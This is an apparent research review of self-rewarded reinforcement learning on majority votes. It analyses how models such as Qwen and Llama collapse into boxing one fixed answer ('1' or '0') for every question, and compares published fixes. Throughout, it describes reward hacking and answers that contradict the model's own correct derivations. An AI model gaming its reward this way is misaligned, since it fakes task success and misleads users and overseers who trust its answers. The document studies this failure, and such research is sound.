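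Real models can also share better reasoning across questions, which would make correct answers more likely instead. The model above therefore shows only that a collapse can happen this way, and that scattered votes make it easier. This fits training collapsing earlier on DAPO than on MATH-12K. It also fits the sudden jump in the SRT vote reward, which a slow drift towards certainty on each question would not produce. The collapse depends on errors on different questions pushing the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues measured this effect, called error coherence, in a later run.

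### What a penalty would need

A constant answer looks perfect on each question separately, so a penalty for it has to compare different questions. Economists and computer scientists had already worked on a similar problem called peer prediction, which is how to pay people for judgments that nobody can check, such as image labels. Paying two raters whenever they agree has the same loophole as the vote, because both can answer "yes" to everything without looking.

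Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a payment for yes-or-no questions under which raters gain nothing by giving the same answer every time. It rewards two raters for agreeing on the same item and subtracts how often their answers agree across different items. Shnayder and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the idea to questions with more than two answers. Under their conditions, honest reports earn at least as much as any other strategy, and strictly more than answers that ignore the item.

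Applied to rollouts, the score is the rate of agreement on the same question minus the rate of agreement across different questions. For the two questions above, it works out as follows:

| Policy | Same question | Different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 102 and 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Question-specific wrong majority: 112 and 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 at random, whatever the question | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

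Any policy whose answers don't depend on the question scores 0, so a policy that always gives the same answer is no longer one of the best possible and does no better than guessing.

How the term enters the reward matters, because GRPO's normalisation can cancel the effect of the obvious method, which is to subtract from the vote reward the share of rollouts for other questions that give the same answer. Suppose that 15 of 16 rollouts answer "1" on every question, and that the remaining rollout for 17 × 6 answers 102, which appears nowhere else. For 17 × 6, the majority rollouts each get 1 − 0.94 = 0.06 and the correct one gets 0. GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +0.26 and −3.87, the same as without the penalty.

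Replacing the vote with a score that compares answers across questions avoids this. Each rollout's score is the share of the other rollouts for its question that give the same answer, minus the share of rollouts for other questions that give that answer. Suppose that two of the 16 rollouts for 17 × 6 answer 102, and that every other rollout in the batch answers 1. The two correct rollouts score 1/15 − 0 ≈ 0.07, and the 14 others score 13/15 − 1 ≈ −0.13. After scaling, the correct rollouts have an advantage of +2.65, compared with −2.65 under the ordinary vote.

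Even this version can't correct a policy whose rollouts already agree on every question. They all score 0, so all the advantages are zero. The term therefore has to act while some disagreement remains. It also doesn't address question-specific errors, since two rollouts that answered 112 would get the same boost as two that answered 102.

A policy could still exploit the reward by copying the first number in each question, answering 17 to "What is 17 × 6?" and 20 to "How many primes are below 20?" Its rollouts would always agree within a question and rarely across questions, so it would score nearly as well as a policy that solved every problem.

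## Repeats of the collapse in 2025 and the fixes tried on them

Four other groups trained models on majority votes, reported that the training eventually failed, and proposed fixes. None of the fixes compares answers to different questions, so each has to prevent a collapse in some other way. One can test each fix by calculating the reward for a policy that gives the same answer to every question. If that reward is still the maximum, the fix can only make the collapse harder to reach.

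The reported failures also need checking, because falling accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model collapsed to giving the same answer to every question. The model might instead have stopped boxing its answers. Distinguishing the two requires the model's outputs, and only one of the four papers prints any from a collapsed model.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

In June 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed CoVo, a reward that also scores a response's intermediate steps. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 16 rollouts per question.

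The paper's evidence that plain majority voting failed is thin. It plots training curves for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and says that performance collapsed, but it prints no outputs from the failed run. It describes a policy that answers "0" to every problem as an example of what could go wrong, but doesn't report observing one. The vote-trained model in the results table had not collapsed. It scored 67.8% on MATH-500, compared with 63.6% before training and 67.4% after GRPO with gold labels.

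CoVo works as follows. The program splits a response into steps and looks at the state $s_i$, meaning the question plus the first $i$ steps. For each final answer $y$ that appeared in the group, it calculates a distance:

$$d(s_i, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid s_i, y_{<j})$$

This is small when the policy $\pi_\theta$ would be likely to write $y$ next. The program then calculates two numbers for each response:

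- **Consistency** is the fraction of states in which the response's own final answer is the closest.
- **Volatility** is the position of the last state in which some other answer is closer, divided by the number of states.

Suppose each rollout for 17 × 6 has four states, the first being the question alone, and ends in either 102 or 112. In a rollout that ends in 102, the model favours 112 in the first state and 102 in the other three, so the rollout's consistency is 3/4 and its volatility is 0. In a rollout that ends in 112, the model favours 102 until the last state, so the consistency is 1/4 and the volatility is 2/4.

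All rollouts with the same final answer get the same reward. The program treats each rollout as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. The reward is the length of the average arrow. This mostly rewards consistency, because volatility matters only when the angles differ, and since they all lie between 0 and 1, it can shorten the average arrow by at most 12%.

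The formula doesn't include the number of votes, so a single rollout that reaches 102 by steady reasoning can beat 15 that reach 112 erratically. This could well help early in training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, correct responses had an average consistency of 0.82 and incorrect ones 0.24.

The advantage disappears as the policy approaches a collapse. If the model favours "1" after any text, a rollout that ends in the correct answer, 102, has a consistency near 0, while rollouts that end in 1 have a consistency of 1. The update then suppresses the correct answer, as majority voting would. A response that boxes 1 immediately has only one state, the question, so it can reach full consistency without any reasoning.

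Zhang and colleagues argue that CoVo would not reinforce a group of entirely wrong responses, because the responses would have low consistency. But consistency can be low only if the group contains a competing answer. They exclude unanimous groups from their analysis because such groups provide little training signal, yet a fully collapsed policy produces only unanimous groups.

CoVo also has a "curiosity" reward for writing less probable text, which was meant to keep the responses varied. This reward doesn't depend on the final answer, so random words in front of a fixed answer, like those the collapsed SRT model wrote, would probably score well.

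On MATH-500, CoVo beat majority voting by only 0.4 points (two questions out of 500) on the smaller Qwen model and 0.2 points (one question) on each of the others. The main evidence for CoVo is therefore its training curves, which show that its rewards stayed accurate for longer.

### One model that derived 142 and boxed 0

The clearest repeat of the collapse is in *Co-rewarding* (2025), by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind CoVo. They trained models on MATH (7,500 questions) and on the 14,109 English questions in DAPO, with 128 questions per step and eight rollouts per question.

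In one published example, a vote-trained model was asked, after its collapse, for $m+n$, where $m/n$ is the value of a nested fraction in lowest terms. The model correctly simplifies the fraction to 109/33 and adds 109 and 33 to get 142. It then writes that the value of $m+n$ is 0 and boxes 0 as its final answer.

This can't be an ordinary mistake about the question, because the model has just written the right answer. One response doesn't prove that the model answered 0 everywhere, but its scores point the same way. These are for Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on votes on DAPO:

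| Test | Before collapse | After collapse |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.4% | 2.8% |
| GSM8K | 64.1% | 4.9% |
| AMC | 40.8% | 1.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.2% | 0% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 26.2% | 24.4% |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects) | 51.1% | 50.2% |

Wrong majorities on individual questions could hardly cause a fall from 73% to 3%, because the policy would keep the answers it got right. The model did nearly as well as before on the last three tests, which don't use boxed answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the damage was mostly limited to what the model puts in the box, and that its reasoning survived.

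The 2.8% may not be the share of MATH-500 problems whose answer is 0. Two other models, which the researchers trained to be confident rather than to agree, also ended at exactly 2.8%, and models trained this way typically end up repeating strings of text. The collapsed model got 64 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems right. These are grade-school word problems, which rarely have 0 as the answer, so the model was probably still solving a few of them.

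Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also collapsed on DAPO, and the accuracy of its votes fell to near zero. The SRT experiments used only Qwen models, so this run fills a gap, but the curves are the only evidence for it.

### Swapping labels between two wordings

The *Co-rewarding* paper has two main fixes. Co-rewarding-I, which the researchers first called Co-Reward, takes the label for a question from the model's answers to a reworded version of it:

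1. Before training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each question in a new setting, with instructions to keep the mathematics and the answer the same. "What is 17 × 6?" might become a question about six trays of 17 rolls.
2. The policy answers each version eight times.
3. The program takes a majority vote on each version separately.
4. The winner among the answers to the reworded question becomes the pseudo-label for the original, and the other way round.

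This punishes mistakes that depend on the wording. If the policy answers 112 to the bare multiplication and 102 to the question about rolls, neither answer earns a reward, because each is scored against the other. Training no longer reinforces an answer merely for being popular on its own version of the question.

Now suppose the policy answers 1 to everything. All eight rollouts for the original question and all eight for the reworded one give 1, so the label each version provides for the other is also 1. All 16 rollouts match their labels and get full reward. The rewording makes no difference because the policy's answer doesn't depend on the question.

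The swap also doesn't help just before that point. If seven of the eight rollouts on each side answer 1 and the eighth gives the correct answer, 102, the correct rollout has an advantage of −2.65 and the others have +0.38, the same as under an ordinary vote.

Zhang and colleagues took the idea from contrastive learning, which trains image models to represent two versions of a picture alike. A model could exploit that method in the same way, by representing every picture identically. SimCLR, one of the systems they cite, prevents this by also pushing the representations of different pictures apart. Co-rewarding-I rewards agreement but has no equivalent step to separate different questions.

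The experiments fit this analysis. On MATH, plain voting became much less accurate after an early peak on all three models the researchers examined closely, mainly on the harder questions, while Co-rewarding-I stayed stable. The gains on MATH-500 were modest:

| Model trained on MATH | Majority vote | Co-rewarding-I | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.6% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 65.2% | 67.6% | 69.6% |
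| Qwen3-8B-Base | 79.8% | 81.2% | 82.6% |

The majority-vote scores evidently come from before the collapse, so the table understates how much a stable run helps someone who can't tell when to stop training.

Co-rewarding-I also collapsed on DAPO. The researchers suggest that the rewordings there were too similar to the originals. They had another model rate the differences, and it estimated that the vocabulary changed by 2% on DAPO and 5% on MATH. The smaller change on DAPO may have affected how easily the policy drifted towards a fixed answer. But plain voting also failed sooner on DAPO in the SRT experiments, and even thorough rewording would not lower the reward of a policy that ignores the question.

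### Labels from a slower copy of the model

Co-rewarding-II takes the vote away from the policy. A second copy of the model, called the teacher, answers each question eight times, and its majority answer is the label. After each step, the program moves the teacher's parameters slightly towards the policy's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{policy}}$$

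If the policy suddenly starts answering 1 to every question, the teacher still answers 102 to 17 × 6, so the policy gets no reward on that question. It gets full reward only where the teacher's answer is also 1.

If both copies answer 1 to every question, the policy always matches the teacher's vote and still gets the best possible score. They can only reach that point gradually, with the teacher picking up each small shift toward 1 before the policy makes the next.

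The schedule for $\alpha$ makes this especially hard late in training, because it raises $\alpha$ from 0.99 to almost 1. The teacher closes about 1% of its gap to the policy per step at the start and almost none by the end. After 330 steps, the longest run in these experiments, the starting model's parameters still make up about a fifth of the final teacher, and the policy's parameters from the last 50 steps make up about 1%. A policy that collapsed near the end of the run would barely affect its labels, so some of the method's stability may come from the teacher having almost stopped changing. A longer run with a constant $\alpha$ would be a harder test.

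Co-rewarding-II did not collapse on any model or dataset the researchers tried. With Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO, it reached 80.6% on MATH-500, compared with 78.6% for training on the majority vote and 86.6% for training on gold labels. Its reported GSM8K score was 94.0%, compared with 87.2% for gold labels, but that comparison is doubtful. The untrained model scored 72% on MATH-500 and only 28% on GSM8K, which is much easier, so much of the GSM8K improvement probably came from how the model formatted its answers.

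They also tried a frozen teacher. As with SRT's stored labels, the policy can no longer maximize its reward by always giving the same answer, but the labels can't improve. In a run with Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO, about 25% of the frozen teacher's labels were right throughout, while the moving teacher's became steadily more accurate. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the policy reached 78.0% on MATH-500 using the frozen teacher, 2.6 points lower than with the moving one. The SRT researchers had found no clear benefit from updating the labels, but they compared stored labels with the policy's own votes, which are much less stable than a slowly moving teacher's.

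### Giving every answer some weight

Yu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RESTRAIN*, still took labels from the policy's own answers but stopped treating the most common answer as the only candidate. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO with the ordinary majority vote, accuracy on MATH-500 rose at first, then collapsed after 50 steps. This could well be the same failure that left the model boxing wrong answers in the *Co-rewarding* experiments, since the model and data match, but the paper shows only the accuracy curve, not the outputs needed to confirm this.

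RESTRAIN has three parts:

1. **Weighting the answers.** The program takes each distinct answer in turn as the label and calculates the GRPO loss for it. It then adds up the losses, giving more weight to more frequent answers. The weights follow a Gaussian curve with a width of 0.5.
2. **Penalising low consensus.** If no answer appears at least three times among the 16 rollouts, the program sets all the rewards to zero and subtracts 1 from every advantage.
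3. **Weighting the questions.** Before training, the starting model answers each question several times. Questions on which it agrees with itself get larger updates for the whole run.

Suppose 16 rollouts give one answer six times, another five times and five more answers once each. The table shows the effect of the first part on the advantages before any division by the standard deviation, assuming the Gaussian is centred on a frequency of 1.

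| Answer | Ordinary vote | Weighted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Given 6 times | +0.63 | +0.06 |
| Given 5 times | −0.38 | +0.02 |
| Given once | −0.38 | −0.10 |

The ordinary vote strongly reinforces the most common answer and suppresses the runner-up, even when it is only one vote behind. With the weights, training barely reinforces or suppresses either of them and mainly suppresses the rare answers. This gives a correct runner-up time to recover, and the policy settles on one answer much more slowly for questions where its answers are scattered.

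When only two answers remain, the weighted losses push in the same direction as the ordinary vote, but less strongly. If 15 rollouts produce 1 and one produces the correct answer, 102, the correct rollout's advantage is −0.66 instead of −0.94. If all 16 produce 1, that is the only label, so every rollout matches it and receives the maximum reward.

The low-consensus penalty doesn't apply to that policy, because 16 matching answers are more than three. It may even add to the pressure to agree. Let $M$ be the number of rollouts that give the most common answer, $n$ the number of rollouts and $\delta$ the size of the penalty. Averaged over the groups the policy might produce, and ignoring the limits GRPO places on large updates, the penalty changes the policy in the direction

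$$-\frac{\delta}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \Pr(M < 3)$$

It raises the probability that at least three rollouts agree. The policy can achieve this by reasoning better, but also by giving one particular answer more often regardless of the question.

RESTRAIN nevertheless remained stable, and beat the ordinary vote by nearly nine points on average. When Yu and colleagues removed one part at a time, only the answer weights turned out to be essential for avoiding a collapse:

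| Version | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary vote | 76.3% | 42.2% |
| Full RESTRAIN | 83.0% | 51.0% |
| Without answer weights | 67.3% | 37.5% |
| Without the low-consensus penalty | 77.3% | 42.1% |
| Without question weights | 82.7% | 47.7% |
| Gold labels | 85.0% | 51.4% |

Giving every distinct answer equal weight made the policy collapse even sooner than using the majority answer alone. The weights therefore have to favour the common answers, but not too strongly.

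The 0.4-point gap between RESTRAIN and gold labels slightly understates RESTRAIN's shortfall. The average includes the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, where RESTRAIN beat gold labels by 7 points after training only on mathematics. Without that test, RESTRAIN averages 44.9% and gold labels 46.9%. RESTRAIN still closed most of the gap between the ordinary vote and gold labels.

### More rollouts, and a vote shared with an older model

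A more obvious remedy is to take more samples, which makes the vote less noisy. Bai, Wu and colleagues tested this in *M-GRPO* (December 2025) by repeating SRT on Qwen3-4B-Base and MATH with 16, 32, 64 and 128 rollouts per question. More rollouts delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The constant-answer test predicts this, because identical answers give a unanimous vote however many are sampled.

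The best checkpoint of these runs scored 79.2% on MATH-500, and the final one scored 47.5%. Bai and colleagues had to pick the best checkpoint by hand, using accuracy, which can't be measured without labels. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 38.3% to 28.5%, below the model's 34.4% before training.

They print no outputs from this run. It can't have completely collapsed to a uniform answer by its final step, because no single answer is correct for nearly half of MATH-500. The policy may have partly collapsed, giving a fixed answer to some questions and solving others, or it may have been failing in another way.

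Their description of two other runs, with Qwen2.5 models, is also hard to interpret. They say the training reward rose and then crashed. If this was the vote reward, the rollouts had stopped agreeing, which is the opposite of a uniform-answer collapse. If they calculated it from gold labels to monitor the run, a fixed answer would cause such a crash. A few sample responses would have shown which of these happened.

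Their fix, M-GRPO, also keeps a slow-moving copy of the model, but the copy votes alongside the policy instead of in its place. The copy supplies a quarter of the rollouts, or eight of 32, and each rollout counts as one vote. M-GRPO scores and trains on only the policy's 24 rollouts.

A policy that always answers 1 immediately gets full reward from this vote, even if the copy still works properly. For 17 × 6, 1 gets 24 votes from the policy and 102 gets eight from the copy. The copy can change the result only while the policy's answers are split. If every policy rollout answers either 1 or 102 and the copy always answers 102, then 1 needs more than two-thirds of the policy's votes to win, rather than more than half. After that, the copy gradually learns to answer 1 too.

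M-GRPO also discards rollouts whose entropy is unusually low for their group before the vote. The cut-off is $Q_1 - 0.75\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of the group's entropies. The filter could remove a few rollouts that skip to a stock answer while the rest still reason through the problem. But because it only removes outliers, it can miss a group whose rollouts all have equally low entropy. It also wouldn't remove the random text in the collapsed SRT responses, which had high entropy.

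With both parts, the model finished at 79.8% on MATH-500, about half a point above the best SRT checkpoint and 32 points above the final one. The improvement therefore comes almost entirely from keeping earlier gains. The researchers also report stable training for models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters.

### Which fixes remove the optimum

The table applies the constant-answer test to each fix, along with the two versions of fixed labels.

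| Fix | Reward for always answering 1 | Did training collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| CoVo | Maximum for the reasoning score | Not reported |
| Co-rewarding-I | Full | Yes, on DAPO |
| Co-rewarding-II | Low at first, full once the teacher also answers 1 | Not reported |
| RESTRAIN | Full | Not reported |
| M-GRPO | Full | Not reported |
| Frozen teacher | Share of questions where the starting model votes for 1 | Not reported |
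| SRT's stored labels | Share of stored labels that are 1 | Not reported |

Only the last two fixes stop the policy from maximizing reward by always giving the same answer. The others make that outcome harder to reach. Co-rewarding-II does this most convincingly, because the policy loses reward if it changes much faster than its teacher.

A fix that only makes the collapse harder to reach may be enough in practice, since someone who needs 300 stable steps doesn't need a guarantee for 30,000. But a stable run is weak evidence that a longer run, or one on different data, would also be stable. For example, Co-rewarding-I would have looked like a complete solution if the researchers had trained only on MATH.

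Fixed labels limit how much a model improves, as Yu and colleagues' comparison on DAPO shows. Training on stored majority answers brought Qwen3-4B-Base to an average of 43.1% on the six tests, less than a point above the ordinary vote and about eight points below RESTRAIN. But every fix that lets the labels improve also allows them to become the same answer for every question. Avoiding that trade-off requires comparing questions with each other or using information from outside the vote, such as a proof checker. Other researchers instead changed what the update reinforces by masking the answer tokens.

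## A science run that reasoned correctly and then answered "0"

Every collapse described so far came from training on mathematics. In April 2026, researchers reported one from training on physics, chemistry and biology questions, and printed two of the collapsed model's responses. The run was part of a study of weak supervision, which means training with very few labels, partly wrong labels or no labels.

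### The set-up

The researchers trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama 3 instruction-tuned models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They used three kinds of task:

- **Maths:** problems from Skywork-OR1, a public collection.
- **Science:** physics, chemistry and biology problems from another collection, SCP-116K.
- **Graph:** two types of puzzle, Quantum Lock and Largest Island, which a program generates.

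Before training, each model answered every candidate question 16 times. The researchers kept only questions the model got right at least once but not every time, and picked them as evenly as they could across that range of accuracy. This selection needs gold labels, so only the reward was label-free. It also removed questions the model never got right, which had been a suspected cause of the SRT collapse on DAPO.

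The runs without labels used 1,024 questions, 64 per step, so one pass took 16 steps. The program took the majority vote over 16 rollouts and used the first eight for the GRPO update. The KL coefficient was 0.001, as in SRT. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on gold labels and on self-certainty, a reward for being confident about each token.

### Two responses that box 0

When trained with majority-vote rewards, Qwen2.5-3B improved on science and then collapsed after 500 steps, or about 31 passes through the training questions. The study's standard run of 496 steps would have ended just before the collapse and looked like a success.

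The two printed responses come from step 846:

| Question | Result of the reasoning | Boxed answer | Vote reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much sucrose in 100 g of water gives a mole fraction of 0.0348? | 0.2 mol × 342 g/mol = 68.4 g | 0 | 1 |
| A torque τ₀ turns a wheel against a resisting torque kω. What is its maximum speed? | τ₀/k | 0 | 1 |

Both results are correct. In the first, 100 g of water is about 5.55 moles, and adding 0.2 moles of sucrose gives the required fraction. In the second, the wheel stops speeding up when kω equals τ₀. A mistake in chemistry or mechanics therefore doesn't explain why the model boxed 0.

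The researchers say the model gave this answer regardless of the question. Two responses aren't enough to establish that, and a count of distinct final answers would have been better evidence. But one answer should be a mass and the other a formula, so it is very unlikely that the model answered 0 both times because it misunderstood each question separately.

Science questions may also make training more likely to settle on a fixed answer. Rollouts can write the same mass with different units or rounding, and the same formula in several ways. The program that compares answers recognises many equivalent forms, but any it misses split the vote, while a plain 0 always matches another 0. This is a guess, as the researchers didn't test it.

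### An answer detached from its reasoning

This model solved the problem and then answered 0, unlike the collapsed SRT model, which wrote incoherent text around its boxed 1. The same thing had already happened in mathematics, in the *Co-rewarding* example where a model derived 142 and boxed 0.

The reasoning can survive because the vote favours responses neither with nor without a derivation, while the KL penalty slightly favours those with one, which are closer to what the starting model would write. Once all the rollouts agree, the vote stops changing the model, so any reasoning still there can remain.

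The SRT model's loss of reasoning is harder to explain. Long attempts may have run out of tokens before reaching a boxed answer, which would have given very short responses an advantage. But the limit in the science run was even tighter, at 2,048 tokens compared with 3,072. Running out of tokens may have been rarer in the science run because the researchers had removed the questions that the model never solved.

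The exploit is harder to spot by reading when the response still contains a correct derivation. Someone skimming the sucrose response would find competent chemistry and notice the problem only by comparing the last line with the rest.

### Which models improved under the vote

The researchers conclude that majority voting worked only for maths-specialised models, naming Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which improved on maths and science. The other models eventually failed. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward on science jumped suddenly and then its test scores fell, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on maths as its training reward rose. Self-certainty did worse still, making even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapse on maths after about 200 steps.

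General-purpose models can also improve if training is short. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, trained four general-purpose Qwen2.5 models for a single pass, with these results on MATH-500:

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.4% | 0% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.8% | 53.6% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
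| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 73.8% |

The 1.5B model's huge gain probably comes mostly from formatting, because the model already solved 55% of the word problems in GSM8K before training. The gains for the two larger models are more convincing. They suggest that general-purpose and maths-specialised models differ partly in how long they can train on votes before something goes wrong.

The smallest model did fail within one pass. Roy and colleagues found that early in training its rollouts often included no correct answer, so the vote could only produce wrong labels. Its score of zero doesn't show whether it gave the same answer to every problem. A model that always boxed a common answer such as 1 would probably get a few of the 500 problems right.

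Specialising in maths does not guarantee safety either. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model from the same family as the one that did well here, until it answered "1" to everything.

The success of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, like the early gains in SRT, may have little to do with the votes. According to Interconnects, the larger Qwen maths model improved with random and incorrect rewards, but Llama 3.2 3B Instruct did not share these gains. So the models that do well under the vote may just be those that improve under almost any reward.

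### Early saturation and unfaithful reasoning

The researchers explain the differences between models using two measurements. One is saturation, the point in training at which the reward levels off. They measured it in runs with gold labels and only eight training questions:

| Model | Saturation step, maths | Gain on MATH-500 by then | Saturation step, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 268 |
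| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 42.6 points | 161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | 61 |

Nearly all the improvement on MATH-500 came before saturation. Afterwards, the two Qwen models gained at most 1.5 more points and Llama's score fell. The researchers conclude that models saturating quickly have memorised the answers to their training questions, while those saturating slowly are learning something they can use elsewhere.

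The other measurement is faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning supports the final answer. OpenAI's o3 model read each response and put it in one of three classes:

- **Aligned (1):** the reasoning is a coherent justification for the answer, whether or not the answer is right.
- **Partially aligned (½):** the reasoning heads towards the answer but has large gaps or inconsistencies.
- **Misaligned (0):** the reasoning contradicts the answer or has nothing to do with it.

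On maths, far fewer of Llama's correct responses than Qwen's had reasoning that supported the answer, which fits the idea that Llama was memorising. Llama's responses were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety can't explain its failure. Most of that variety was in responses whose reasoning didn't support their answers.

This account fits Llama better than it fits the science collapse. In the faithfulness test on science, which again used gold labels and eight questions, every model had a high share of aligned responses. Yet Qwen2.5-3B learned to box 0 on science after deriving a different answer, so faithful reasoning under gold labels evidently doesn't guarantee it under the majority vote.

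Saturation also means different things under the two rewards. A model trained with gold labels reaches a high reward by answering its training questions correctly, even if only from memory, whereas one trained with votes can reach a high reward by giving the same answer to every question.

Another experiment in the study more directly implicates the vote. The researchers replaced some of the gold labels with the model's own most common wrong answer from 96 samples per question, and kept these labels fixed during training. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, so wrong labels alone don't explain why Qwen2.5-3B collapsed on science. Like SRT's stored labels, these labels couldn't change to match the policy if it drifted towards giving the same answer to every question.

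Faithfulness may be more useful for detecting this exploit than for explaining it. The sucrose response fits the definition of misaligned, and a judge model can identify that without a gold label. But the judge would miss a wrong majority answer that is specific to one question, because coherent reasoning towards a wrong answer counts as aligned. The judge is also imperfect. On 16 test responses, o3's agreement with two other judge models was 0.75 and 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

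### Preparing Llama before the vote

If unfaithful reasoning causes the failures, teaching a model to reason faithfully before reinforcement learning should help. The researchers tested this with two kinds of preparation on Llama3.2-3B, from the model family that had failed most consistently.

The first was continual pretraining of the base model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The second was fine-tuning on 43,500 maths questions. One version of the fine-tuning data included full reasoning traces, and the other gave only the final written solution. They then trained each model on maths with the vote reward, allowing responses of up to 8,192 tokens.

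| Starting model | Test results under the vote |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned Llama | Flat or falling |
| Base model, fine-tuned on solutions only | Flat or falling |
| Base model, fine-tuned on reasoning traces | Modest gains |
| Extra pretraining, then solutions only | No substantial gains |
| Extra pretraining, then reasoning traces | Largest gains |

The gains came from the reasoning traces, and the extra pretraining helped only when combined with them. The gains extended to a set of science questions, although all the training had been on maths. Fine-tuning on traces also raised the share of aligned responses, as the researchers had predicted.

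However, the preparation relied on checked answers. The researchers kept only reasoning traces that ended in the correct answer, and the model had seen 43,500 of them before the label-free stage began. That is more than 40 times the number of questions in the earlier vote experiments, and so many verified solutions would be hard to get in a field where nobody has the answers.

The result is also little evidence about how to prevent a uniform answer. Rising test scores show that the prepared models hadn't collapsed by the end of their runs. But the reward was the same as before, so always boxing 0 would still have earned the maximum. If these runs had the study's standard length of 496 updates, they were also shorter than the run in which Qwen2.5-3B collapsed.

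It isn't clear that the preparation cured this failure. The unprepared Llama model got worse while its reward rose, but that could equally happen if it gave a different wrong answer to each question. The researchers didn't report a similar preparation for Qwen2.5-3B, the model they had seen giving 0 as its boxed answer.

Preparation could plausibly delay a uniform answer by making it rarer at the start. Suppose a model boxes 0 after an unrelated derivation once in 100 rollouts, and fine-tuning on faithful traces cuts this to once in 10,000. If the other answers are all different, 0 wins the vote when it appears in at least two of the 16 rollouts. The chance of this falls from about one in 90 to about one in 830,000. At 64 questions per step, 0 would then win about once every 13,000 steps, instead of once every step or two.

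These numbers are invented and overstate the protection, because training on other questions can make 0 more common in the meantime. A direct test would be to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B on reasoning traces, train it on the same science questions well past step 846, and count how many different answers it still gives.

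## A run measured answer by answer, and the effect of masking the answer tokens

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the final answers at every step of a run that collapsed, which is much better evidence than two or three printed responses. They then prevented the collapse by leaving the answer tokens out of the training update.

### Every rollout answers 1

The run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small general-purpose model, on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Each step used 128 problems, so one pass took 58 steps. The model generated eight rollouts per problem, or 1,024 per step. The KL coefficient was 0.005.

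Over the last 50 steps, the share of rollouts giving the most common answer and the share answering "1" both approached 100%. The model was therefore converging on "1" for every question, rather than on a different wrong answer for each.

Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. About 2.4% of the gold labels are 1, so the model scored about what it would have by always answering "1", and there is no sign that it was still solving problems with other answers.

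Meanwhile, the average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. The maximum is 2: a rollout earns 1 for agreeing with the majority and 1 for putting its answer in a readable box. At an average of 1.996, at most about four of the 1,024 rollouts in a step disagreed with their majority.

This breakdown covers only one model, but Ye and colleagues describe the same pattern across the models they trained on votes. The number of distinct final answers in a batch fell rapidly along with accuracy, until all the answers in a batch were the same, and then all the answers across successive batches were too.

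They also print a response like those in the science run. Asked for the sum of the positions of a curve's two vertical asymptotes, the model correctly finds −2/3 and −1 and adds them to get −5/3, but gives 1 as its boxed answer.

The KL divergence from the starting model stayed low throughout the collapse, although it had jumped in the SRT run and so looked like a possible warning sign. When Ye and colleagues measured the answer tokens separately, they found that the divergence rose sharply there and much more slowly on the reasoning. Averaging over a whole response hides a change to the few tokens at its end, so anyone using KL divergence as an alarm should measure it on the answer alone.

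### The answer's double role

Ye and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fact that the answer sets the reward and the update then directly reinforces that same answer. The model can therefore raise its reward by making a popular answer more likely inside the box, whatever reasoning comes before it.

Their proof begins at the point where the model is about to write its answer. The score it gives to a possible answer $k$ on question $x$ is

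$$\ell_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's internal state, which depends on the question and the reasoning so far. The weights $w_k$ and the bias $b_k$ are the same for every question. A higher score makes the answer more probable. The argument has five steps:

1. For one question with $G$ rollouts, the update changes $b_k$ in proportion to $\frac{1}{G}\sum A_i$, summed over the rollouts that gave answer $k$. This is positive for the majority answer and negative for the others.
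2. Since all questions share $b_k$, raising it makes answer $k$ more likely on every question.
3. Answer $k$ then wins more votes, which raises $b_k$ again.
4. Once nearly every rollout gives answer $k$, the policy stays there, because training suppresses any rollout that disagrees.
5. The KL penalty adds up over tokens, so changing a few answer tokens costs less than changing all the reasoning.

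The argument is weak between its first two steps, because an answer that wins on one question can lose on another, as in the earlier example with 1,000 questions. The loop starts only if "1" gains more across the batch than it loses, and the proof assumes that it does. The proof therefore shows that a collapse can start and that it lasts, but not that votes "inevitably" lead to collapse, as the paper claims.

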